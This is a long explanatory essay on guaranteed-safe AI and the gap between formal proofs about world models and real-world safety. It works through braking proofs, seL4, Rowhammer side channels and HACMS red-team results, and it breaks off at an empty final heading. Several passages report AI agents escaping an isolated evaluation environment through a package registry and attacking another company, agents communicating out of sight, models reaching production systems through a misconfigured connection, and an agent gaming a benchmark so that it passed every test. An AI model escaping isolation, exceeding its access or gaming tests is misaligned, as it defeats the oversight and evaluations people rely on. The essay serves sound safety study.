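# The gap between safety proved in a model and safety in the real world

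## What a safety proof about a model establishes

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for giving an AI system a mathematical guarantee of safety before it may act. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for several research programmes that share this plan. The paper starts from the weakness of testing as evidence of safety. Developers mostly check a new AI model by running evaluations and by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour. These tests can find failures, but a clean result may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong places. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

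GS AI takes its remedy from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. The system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of what may happen in the system's surroundings as a result of each of its actions.
- The **safety specification** is a formal statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable.
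- The **verifier** is the procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

The AI can remain a black box because the guarantee covers its behavior, not its inner workings. The proof needs a world model because most of the properties people care about concern outcomes. Without one, a verifier could prove that a dosing program never prints a number above 50, but to prove that the program never poisons a patient, it needs some description of how a dose affects the body.

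### The guarantee as the 2024 paper defines it

Definition 3.1 of the paper sets three criteria. First, the specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. Second, the verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". The guarantee can be a proof covering all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or, more weakly, an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer. Third, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

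An appendix restates the definition in symbols. Let $S$ be the set of world states, $A$ the actions and $O$ the observations.

- A policy $\pi$ takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model is a function $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$. Given a state and an action, it returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
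- A specification $\psi$ takes a policy and a world model and returns a score between 0 and 1.
- A verifier $V_\psi$ takes the same two inputs and computes or estimates that score. Its output is a set of numbers, such as an interval.

A GS AI system is a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$ whose score $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ lies in a permissible set. If a score of 1 means certain compliance, that set might be all scores above 0.99999.

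The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that nobody can assign it a single probability. For example, an engineer may have no defensible estimate of how likely a given pedestrian is to step off the kerb. The engineer can then put both behaviours in the model, and the verifier must check the specification against each.

The tuple's four members do not include the real world. The verifier takes $m$ as an input and uses it to calculate a score. Given the same policy and a different $m$, it may return a different score, and each score will be correct for its model. Only the third criterion ties $m$ to reality, and the people who build the model are responsible for meeting it. The verifier does not check whether they have, because it has nothing to compare $m$ with.

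How much the model must include depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the model need not be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the setting. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) gives the example of a steam locomotive, which stays on its rails except in very rare circumstances, so its safety case can leave out streets, fields and beaches. Few uses of AI are confined in this way. Worden argues that the unforeseen consequences of AI fall on the human social world as much as on the physical one, so a world model used to veto harmful outputs has to predict people as well as objects. A broad specification such as "cause no human harm" is closer to what people want than a narrow one, but it requires the model to include more effects.

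### A car that stops in the model

Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its controller brakes fully for an obstacle 35 m ahead. Elementary mechanics gives the braking distance as

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The world model consists of this formula, a level road, brakes that act at once, and $\mu = 0.7$, a common figure for dry pavement. The specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle. The formula gives 29.1 m, which leaves 5.9 m to spare.

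A proof has to cover every instant of the braking, which no list of checked instants can do. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe the usual solution, which is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out a violation. The invariant here is $v^2 < 2\mu g x$, where $x$ is the distance left to the obstacle.

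1. It holds at the start, since $v^2$ is 400 and $2\mu g x$ is about 481.
2. Braking preserves it, since each metre takes 13.7 off both sides. Once the car is at rest, nothing changes.
3. It excludes a collision. At the obstacle $x$ would be zero, and $v^2$ would have to be less than zero.

So the car stops in time, and the proof is valid.

If rain lowers $\mu$ to 0.4, the car needs 51.0 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h. The proof is still valid, but its second step holds in the model, where each metre of braking reduces $v^2$ by 13.7, and not on the wet road, where each metre reduces it by 7.8. The proof establishes that the car stops *if* the road and the car behave as the model describes. A little algebra makes that condition more precise. The car stops within 35 m on any level road where the friction coefficient stays above about 0.58, and only a measurement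 can settle whether this road meets that condition.

Highway engineers know the weakness of using a single friction value. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (1994), a design manual from the American association of state highway officials, uses the same formula in other units and warns that one value has to represent friction over the whole change of speed. Measured friction falls as the initial speed rises. It also varies with tyre pressure, tread depth, the type and condition of the pavement, and any water, mud, snow or ice on the road. The manual therefore bases its design values on wet roads, including surfaces near the end of their useful lives.

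Copying that caution into the world model would fix this error but not others. Even on a dry road, a 0.3-second delay before the brakes take effect uses up the entire margin. A downhill slope also lengthens the stopping distance, and the manual has a separate formula for that case.

The wet road is an example of the model gap, a difference between the world model and the real world that could make a proved property false in reality. The specification gap is a difference between what the specification says and what people mean by safe. Even on a perfectly modelled road, a car could avoid the obstacle by braking so hard that a lorry hits it from behind, and it would still meet the specification as written.

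### Why another proof does not help

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second proof, showing that the model is right, is not generally available. The paper is about software produced by AI agents, but it has the same structure as GS AI, in which an evaluator checks an implementation against requirements, under a model of the environment where the implementation will run.

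They use "evaluation gap" for cases where a test suite passes a program that breaks its requirements in a situation that the model allows but no test covers. A sound proof closes this gap because it covers every execution the model allows, and this is its only advantage over testing.

To certify that the model gap is closed, one would have to show that the model represents every real-world condition that could affect the result. No reasoning inside the model can establish this, because it is a claim about what the model leaves out. Krentsel and colleagues consider two ways around this problem.

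One alternative to proving safety in a model is to test the system in the real world, but tests sample only some conditions. There are too many others to try them all, and some, such as large outages and security breaches, can be too slow, costly or dangerous to try. Others do not yet exist at the time of the test.

The other option is to write a formal description of the world itself and prove the system safe relative to that, but this description is also a model. The car's engineers could replace the constant $\mu$ with equations for a film of water under a tyre, and could prove that the controller copes with every depth of water. That proof would not cover spilled diesel. Each addition makes the model cover more of the world, but doesn't show that the model includes everything important.

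A model can also become inaccurate after the proof is done. Workloads, hardware and adversaries change, and deploying a system can change how the people around it behave. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the possibility that human drivers will drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. Deploying the cars could then invalidate a traffic model that was accurate when it was used to prove them safe.

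*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and its specification, are compatible. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead. Both descriptions use the terms of one underlying model, and the proof does not establish how that model relates to the world. Simulations don't establish this either, since people build them from the same models. Smith's example was the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar signals reflected off the rising moon. Nobody had proved that system correct, but Smith argued that there would have been no reason to expect a proof to reveal the problem, because the designers' model did not include the moon.

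Kang and Kim reach the same conclusion using mathematical logic. A proof of safety applies to a deployed system only if four conditions hold, and the proof establishes none of them. The verifier must accept only genuine proofs, the underlying mathematical theory must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must match what people mean by it, and the model must correspond to the deployed system. The model gap concerns the fourth condition. The correspondence determines, for example, which physical channels count as inputs. Because it is not a premise of the proof, no derivation can show that it is wrong, and someone has to compare the model with the system from outside the proof.

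Kang and Kim's example is the breach of July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The designers had treated the environment's package registry only as a way to fetch software, but the real registry could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim write that a proof that agents could not escape the modelled environment would have been valid, and that the agents would have escaped the real one anyway.

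As Krentsel and colleagues state, the argument applies only to open and changing systems. It does not apply to an 8-bit adder whose only requirement is to output $(x + y) \bmod 256$ for every pair of inputs, under fixed Boolean rules. The model can contain all 65,536 pairs, and one can certify that both the model gap and the specification gap are closed. This is possible because the "world" here consists of Boolean rules. Timing, power consumption and heat tolerance are properties of a physical chip, and each would require an extension of the model that might have its own gaps.

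### Six levels of world model

No one can prove that a model fits the world, but some models are more doubtful than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. The levels also differ in the evidence that the model fits the world.

| Level | World model | Evidence of fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | Nothing separate to examine |
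| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Accuracy of its predictions on the cases tried |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already made |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-drafted, that human experts have fully audited | Expert judgement of each stated assumption |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The proof, plus the experimental record of physics |
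| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | None needed |

Level 1 provides little assurance of safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a learned world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, dynamics or execution can each lead to unsafe decisions. A simulator trained on a dry summer of driving could predict the next dry day almost perfectly and still be wrong about wet roads. Level 2 is a better check, but it compares the model with known science, so it helps less where no one has yet written down a good model.

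At level 3 the assumptions are written down, so a reviewer who reads "$\mu = 0.7$" can object to it. Unwritten assumptions are harder to spot. Auditing the assumptions matters more when a machine drafts the model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, cites a 2025 case study in which GPT-5 usually produced formal models with correct syntax, but whether those models were semantically accurate remained unresolved.

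Level 5 avoids the model gap entirely by requiring a specification to hold in every possible world, but few useful specifications can meet that requirement. Returning a sorted list is one that can, whereas no car can stop in every possible world because some worlds have no friction.

That leaves level 4 as the most ambitious option for a system that acts on physical things. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such models to take immense resources to build and verify, and suggest assembling them from modules, much as science treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. They also say that models engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, would reach level 4 or 5. That seems too high, because the braking formula is also a hand-written model, and its friction coefficient comes from road tests rather than fundamental physics. By the paper's own definitions, the formula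 belongs at level 3.

The paper concedes in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would be insufficient for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from the laws of physics alone. These facts are initial conditions, which people have to infer from data and observation, with conservative allowances for what they don't know. Similarly, in the car example, a complete physics of rubber, water and asphalt would precisely predict the friction of a wet road, but someone would still have to check whether the road was wet.

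## How to find what the model leaves out

Some omissions from a world model are much easier to find than others. An inspector can learn the scope of a proof by reading it. Checking the physics takes measurements, and finding a route of influence that the designers never considered may take months of hostile testing. So it makes sense to start with the documents, then check the physical system, and finish with what could change once the system is in use.

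### What the proof covers

Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked its onboard software with a verification tool called PropCheck. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics whom *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers, points out that this guaranteed only that the software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. The guarantee did not cover the physical process of landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software.

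Dickson also roughly estimates the size of the remainder. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%. The percentages pool many different missions, so they are not an estimate for Perseverance. But for any guarantee, an inspector can ask what share of the ways the system could cause harm the proof covers.

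seL4 is an operating-system kernel whose developers proved its C code correct. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what lies outside that proof, including about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, and any device that writes to memory directly and could therefore overwrite the kernel. With this list, an inspector can check a few specific assumptions instead of reviewing many thousands of lines of code. The developers expect these assumptions to cause far more trouble than errors in the proof. If a guarantee comes without such a list, the inspector has to reconstruct one first.

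### Dynamics and starting conditions

If the proof does cover physical behaviour, the inspector has to check that the equations and starting values match the real system. Robotics engineers have the most experience of this problem, because they often train robots in simulation and then see them do worse on real hardware, a loss called the sim-to-real gap. Contact and friction are hard to simulate because forces change abruptly when two surfaces meet, and depend on how soft, rough or worn the surfaces are. A simulator may also apply each command at once, while a real brake responds after a delay. Real sensors add noise, so a controller that received exact positions in simulation has to act on approximate ones.

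Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and the hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents this as a success for simplified models, but concedes that the approximation has no certified error bound. Nobody has established how wrong it can be, so it can't serve as a premise in a safety proof.

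Small errors can also combine. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues describe a robot that approaches a hidden obstacle and loses track of where it is. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. Planners also tend to pick actions about which the model is too optimistic, because they search for actions with good predicted outcomes. An error rate measured on random actions will therefore understate the error rate on the actions the system takes.

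Krentsel and colleagues report a software case of the same effect. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The benchmark used predictable values, so the agent's program regenerated them instead of storing them. The program ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test.

To measure a sim-to-real gap, engineers run the same controller on the same task in simulation and in the real world. Suppose it succeeds in 95 of 100 simulated runs and 16 of 20 real ones. The measured gap is 15 percentage points, but a 95% confidence interval for the real success rate runs from about 56% to 94%, so the true gap could be much smaller or much larger. The two rates also don't show what causes the gap. To find the cause, engineers have to record forces, delays and positions in both settings and find where they begin to differ.

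Starting conditions are a separate difficulty. Dickson argues that nobody can collect complete enough data about the world to initialise an accurate model, and cites a Google project that mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a proof can often use a bound, such as a temperature below 50 degrees, instead of an exact value. That is a good answer for temperature or road friction, but a weaker one for a human body, where it is unclear which quantities to bound. In either case, the inspector should ask what range the proof allows for each starting value and who has checked that the real value lies inside it.

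### Side channels

A side channel is a physical or informational route that the model doesn't represent, through which a system affects or leaks to its surroundings. Better measurements of the model's existing variables won't reveal a side channel, because the model has no variable for it.

Rowhammer is a side channel in ordinary computer memory. Berger and Naseredini (2026), in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, explain how it works:

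1. Memory chips of the common type, DRAM, store each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows. They leak, so the memory controller rewrites every row, typically once every 64 milliseconds.
2. To read or write any bit, the controller has to activate the whole row by raising the voltage on a shared wire.
3. Each activation slightly speeds up the leakage in neighbouring rows. One activation does no harm.
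4. A program that activates the same row often enough between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring capacitor past the threshold that separates a 1 from a 0. On older chips this took over a hundred thousand activations, and on modern ones it takes tens of thousands.
5. The bit has now flipped. As *HammerSim* (2026) adds, refreshing the row after that point does not restore the lost value.

Repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in an adjacent row, even if the program never writes to those bits and has no permission to. Berger and Naseredini give an example of a program that sets $x$ to 1 and then adds 1 to $y$ forever. On ideal memory, we can prove that $x$ stays equal to 1 because no later instruction assigns anything to it. On real memory, if $x$ and $y$ occupy adjacent rows, every access to $y$ disturbs $x$, and the probability that $x$ still equals 1 falls with each pass.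 (A real processor's cache would absorb most of these accesses, so attackers use access patterns that get past it.) Flipping one bit in the tables that control access to memory can give an attacker access to all of it, and attackers can do this from JavaScript on a web page.

One defence places important data in memory rows that are far apart. Berger and Naseredini proved in the proof assistant Lean that a program protected this way behaves exactly as it would on ideal memory, whatever the probabilities of bit flips, if the protected rows are at least a "blast radius" apart and the program accesses no memory outside the protected layout. The blast radius is the greatest distance at which an access can disturb a bit. It depends on the chip, and engineers can only approximate it by experiment. One attack, Half-Double, flipped bits beyond the immediate neighbours of the rows it accessed. So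 the proof again depends on a measurement, as with the friction coefficient of the road.

Other side channels leak information from a system. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter, lower-case password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. We can prove that it accepts only the right password, which is one of about 209 billion possibilities. But each correct letter makes the check take slightly longer, so an attacker who can time it can work out the password letter by letter, with at most 26 guesses for each, or 208 in all. A chip's power draw can also leak secrets, because it varies with the data the chip processes.

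Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, announced in August that it had proved confidentiality for the seL4 kernel on AArch64, a 64-bit Arm architecture. The proof shows that the kernel prevents an application from learning information without authorisation. The seL4 developers say that this holds only for the channels in their hardware model, and that timing is not one of them.

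Isolation also fails where nobody has attempted a proof. METR's August 2026 investigation of the July evaluation at OpenAI found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. An inspector can look for such communication routes by listing everything the system can physically affect, including time, heat, power, shared memory and shared services, and asking who else can observe or influence each of them.

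### Interfaces between proved and unproved parts

Most verified systems also contain unverified code, and the proof depends on assumptions about what that code does. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues tested how well such assumptions hold in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They read the source code and subjected the programs to duplicated packets, lost packets and disk errors.

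The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, although they searched for protocol bugs specifically and spent more than eight months on the work.

Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a whole client request, and the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Verdi also erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can drop or duplicate packets, and a duplicated update could overwrite newer data. In all three cases the proof was sound, but it relied on an assumption that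 the surrounding code did not satisfy.

The bugs in the tools and specifications were less visible. Two of the tool bugs could make the verifier accept incorrect programs. The researchers exposed a weak specification by changing seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification.

The location of the bugs makes them easier to look for, because the interface components typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the code on which the proofs relied. Fonseca and colleagues tested these components with a toolkit that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Their study covered only three research prototypes and excluded faults in the operating system and hardware.

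Still, the C compiler CompCert had a similar pattern of faults. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that random tests of C compilers found bugs in CompCert's front end, which was then unverified, and in its hardware model. The tests found middle-stage bugs in every other compiler tested but none in CompCert, whose middle stages were verified.

### Whether this is the machine in the proof

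Dickson also objects that a buyer may not be able to confirm that a machine matches the one in a safety proof. Suppose someone has proved that a certain DNA synthesis machine cannot make anything dangerous. The buyer still needs to know that the machine on the bench has the same circuits, no manufacturing defects and no hidden backdoor. A thorough inspection might mean taking the machine apart, and giving inspectors that much access creates security risks of its own. The customer of an online AI service, who has no machine to inspect, is in a worse position.

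The usual reply relies on authentication. A manufacturer seals a secret key inside a chip. When a customer sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip returns that number with a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs both with the key. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program in the proof. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes protecting the key with hardware that erases it when it detects tampering, so that the chip can no longer sign anything.

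This largely answers the objection for software, even on a remote machine, but it does less for hardware. A valid signature shows that the chip holds the key its maker installed, but a chip with a defect or a factory-installed backdoor can also produce one. The fingerprint describes the software as it was when loaded, so it doesn't record a bit that Rowhammer flips later. Someone still has to inspect the factory and test samples of its chips, which supports Dickson's conclusion that guarantees about physical machines need continuing physical inspection.

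More often the mismatch will be a simple mistake. Krentsel and colleagues describe security evaluations in which Claude models worked under prompts stating that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in a partner's environment had left a connection open. In three of 141,006 reviewed runs, the models reached the internet and got into the production systems of three organisations. Nobody had proved anything about that environment, but a proof that assumed isolation would not have applied to it.

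A proof may also cover only some versions of a product. Developers have to extend the seL4 kernel's proofs to each processor architecture, and until Proofcraft finished this work for AArch64 in August 2026, the proof of confidentiality applied only to other architectures.

### What changes after deployment

Even an accurate model of the right machine can go out of date. Suppose a proof assumes that 100,000 activations of a memory row between refreshes are harmless. That assumption was reasonable for some older chips but is false for many newer ones, so replacing the memory could invalidate the proof even if the software stays the same. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a graphics-processor program that runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it.

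People also adapt, as the history of Rowhammer defences shows. Memory manufacturers introduced Target Row Refresh, which tracks heavily activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the attacks that got around it. TRRespass hammered many rows at once, so the tracker overflowed and missed some. SMASH synchronised its accesses with the refresh commands, and Zenhammer extended such attacks to some of the newer DDR5 memory. A model based on the attacks known when Target Row Refresh came out would soon have been wrong, partly because the defence gave attackers a reason to invent new ones.

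A newer defence counts the activations of every row. Qu and Saileshwar (2026), in *AutoPRAC*, point out that designers still evaluate it against attack patterns devised by hand, and that its security has not been formally verified. Their tool searches for attacks automatically using model checkers, which are programs that systematically explore a system's possible states.

Repairs can also open new side channels. A Rowhammer defence briefly blocks access to memory when it refreshes a threatened row, and *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) shows that an attacker can extract information from the resulting delays. An inspector should therefore ask which changes would invalidate each assumption, including changes people make in response to the system, and who would notice those changes.

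### What held in HACMS

Verified systems did well against skilled attackers in the best-documented test, despite the many ways a guarantee can fail. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, set out to build vehicle software without the bugs that hackers exploit. At the start, professional attackers known as the red team spent six weeks on each unmodified vehicle and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. In one demonstration they took over a quadcopter in mid-flight.

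The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved three properties of it, which Fisher and colleagues describe. The software was memory-safe, which rules out a large class of attacks. It dropped every message that was malformed or unauthenticated. Every valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually take effect at the motor controller. Jamming the radio would not violate this last property, because it covers only messages that arrive.

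The red team had another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, to disrupt the new quadcopter wirelessly, and failed. In the second phase the researchers added seL4 to divide the onboard mission computer into two partitions, one for the critical code and one for Linux and an unverified camera application. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition and could run any code there. During a flight test its attack destroyed the camera application but didn't affect the flight-critical functions. The attackers couldn't break out of the partition on the quadcopter, or on a Boeing helicopter with similar software.

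This is strong evidence, because the attackers had more knowledge and access than most real ones would, and had broken into the same vehicles before the rebuild. But it supports only a narrow claim. The proofs covered software, memory and messages, and did not show that the quadcopter would avoid a tree. The organisers ruled out physical access and assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so they did not test Rowhammer, which could in principle let code in the Linux partition disturb the other partition's memory.

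## How to bound and monitor the model's error

Even after careful inspection, some difference between the model and the world will remain. Engineers can quantify that difference, widen the model until it covers the difference, or monitor for it while the system runs. Each method replaces the assumption that the model is right with a weaker assumption, which also needs evidence.

### An error budget

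Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest bound in a footnote. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe in the model for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The system then stays safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

This is the probability that the model is right at every step. It is a lower bound because a wrong prediction does not always cause harm.

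The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Suppose a car's controller takes ten steps a second and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. Over 1,000 steps, under two minutes of driving, the guarantee is 90%. Over 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes, it is 37%. A 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.000001.

In the footnote, the model is either right or wrong at each step, but many models predict probabilities. For these, the usual measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model gives a 3% chance of a skid and the true chance is 5%, the distance is at least 0.02. Suppose that the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, and that the safety property holds in the model with probability $1-\delta$.

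1. When two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, a standard result called coupling says that one can draw an outcome from each so that the two outcomes match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
2. Start the model and the world in the same state and draw their next states in this way. As long as they have matched so far, they match at the next step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
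3. The probability that they part at some point in $n$ steps is therefore at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is never more than $n\varepsilon$.
4. The property can fail in reality only if it fails in the model, which has probability at most $\delta$, or if the model and the world have parted.

So the property holds in reality with probability at least $1-\delta-n\varepsilon$. For $\delta = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 10{,}000$ steps, this lower bound is 98.9%.

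Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, describe two systems that differ by $\varepsilon$ at each step and whose chances of reaching a goal within $n$ steps differ by exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Better mathematics therefore cannot give a smaller general bound from $\varepsilon$ and $n$ alone. The paper also reports a more useful bound for tasks that end. If the two systems agree on which states make the goal unreachable, their chances of ever reaching it differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled. For a delivery robot that takes 200 steps on average, the bound is $200\varepsilon$, even if some deliveries take much longer.

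### Where the error rate comes from

Testing is the obvious way to get the value of $\varepsilon$ that these formulas need. According to *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), $N$ independent trials without a failure support a failure rate below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To support a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, engineers need about 3 million trials without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. Counting each mile as a trial, the formula gives only 63% confidence in that conclusion.

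The trials also have to be independent. At ten steps a second, a car completes 3 million steps in 83 hours, but successive steps share the same road, weather and tyres, so 83 hours of driving in dry weather is weak evidence about the model's error in rain.

Even 3 million independent trials only bound the model's average error over the conditions tested. Suppose the model is always wrong about ice, and one trial in ten million involves ice. The trials will probably include no ice, and it will be correct to conclude from them that the average error is below one in a million. But if the model predicts a quick, safe trip across a frozen lake, a policy optimised against the model may take that route every day. A low average error is not enough, because the bound $1-\delta-n\varepsilon$ requires the error to be at most $\varepsilon$ in every state the policy reaches.

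He and colleagues separate the modelling errors from the sampling error. They show that the real failure rate is below a threshold $\theta$ if

$$\text{simulated failure rate} + E_{\text{sampling}} + E_{\text{system}} + E_{\text{environment}} < \theta$$

The sampling error arises because engineers can run only finitely many simulations. The system error comes from differences between the simulated machine and the real one, and the environment error comes from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones.

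He et al. mention a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items, or 10 per 100,000, for robots that handle objects. If such a robot fails on 20 of a million simulated items, its simulated failure rate is 2 per 100,000, with a sampling error of about 1 per 100,000. To stay within the threshold, the other two errors can then total at most 7 per 100,000. More simulation would shrink the sampling error but not the other two, which depend on how well the simulation matches reality. He et al. say that both are hard to calculate, and their suggestions for doing so are mostly directions for research.

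They apply this sum only outside a region of scenarios that engineers have formally verified, and count the risk inside that region as zero. Zero is correct only if the verification model is sound there, so the model gap remains inside the region, and no error term accounts for it.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that avoids estimating the simulator's error. It requires a safe controller that already runs in the real environment. Engineers train a replacement in simulation, then evaluate it on recordings of the old controller. They weight each run's safety costs by how much more or less likely the new controller would have been to take the recorded actions. If it would have been twice as likely as the old one to take a run's actions, that run's costs count double. The engineers deploy the new controller only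 if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is below a limit.

If the simulator is bad, the test needs more real data or the candidates fail it, but the test is still valid. Dejavu also divides a fixed risk budget among an unlimited series of replacements, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe one stays bounded. In three benchmark tasks with deliberately optimistic simulators, it met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods.

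However, the "real" environments in those benchmarks were also simulations. The guarantee assumes that the real dynamics stay fixed and that the recorded runs are independent. It also assumes that the new controller resembles the old one, because the recordings contain no evidence about actions the old controller never took. "Safe" means a low average cost, so a controller can count as safe even if it causes a rare disaster.

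### Models that allow more than can happen

A sound overapproximation deals with error differently, by replacing a precise prediction that may be wrong with a range that should contain the truth.

People are the clearest case for using a set of possible behaviours with no probabilities attached. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest modelling each person as a set of this kind and checking the specification against every combination of behaviours.

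Another footnote in the paper states the condition for a sound model. Let $f$ be the real dynamics, $g$ the model's dynamics, and $a$ the relation that links each real state to the model states that describe it. The model is sound if

$$f \mathbin{;} a \;\preceq\; a \mathbin{;} g$$

where the semicolon means "and then". On the left, the real system takes a step and someone describes the result in the model's terms. On the right, someone describes the present state and the model takes a step. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the right side allows everything on the left. If the real car could be 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 18 m/s after the next step, the model must allow that distance and speed too.

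If this condition holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, so error does not accumulate as it does in the error budget. But nobody has a complete description of $f$, so in most engineering work people can test the condition but not prove it, and must assume it holds.

The extra caution lowers the safe speed for the car in the earlier proof. Its model can allow every friction coefficient above some minimum instead of a single value. The highest speed from which the car always stops within 35 m is then $\sqrt{2\mu g \times 35}$, where $\mu$ is that minimum.

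| Friction allowed by the model | Highest safe speed | Time to drive 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 21.9 m/s (79 km/h) | 8 minutes |
| 0.4 or more | 16.6 m/s (60 km/h) | 10 minutes |
| 0.1 or more | 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) | 20 minutes |

A minimum friction coefficient of 0.4 covers the wet road where the original proof's guarantee failed, and 0.1 covers most ice. Each further uncertainty lowers the maximum speed. For example, if the brakes may also take up to 0.3 seconds to act, the maximum in the middle row falls from 16.6 to 15.4 m/s. If the minimum friction were set to zero, the model would be sound on every road, but the car could never move.

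The minimum friction coefficient still needs evidence. If wet ice has a coefficient of 0.05, a car travelling at 8.3 m/s needs 70 m to stop, so even the most cautious row of the table is wrong. A range is at least easier to test than a probability, because a single measurement below the minimum refutes it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example from biology. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could check every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This is much easier than simulating a human body, but the paper acknowledges that it would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

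He and his colleagues think this drawback will rule out the approach for machines such as self-driving cars and household robots. To include every rare case, engineers have to widen the model so far that it treats many harmless situations as dangerous, and the resulting bound on risk is too loose to be useful. The objection is weaker where engineers can control the surroundings. A warehouse operator can keep the floor dry and people out, which narrows the range of conditions the model has to cover without making it less sound.

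### Backup plans and short horizons

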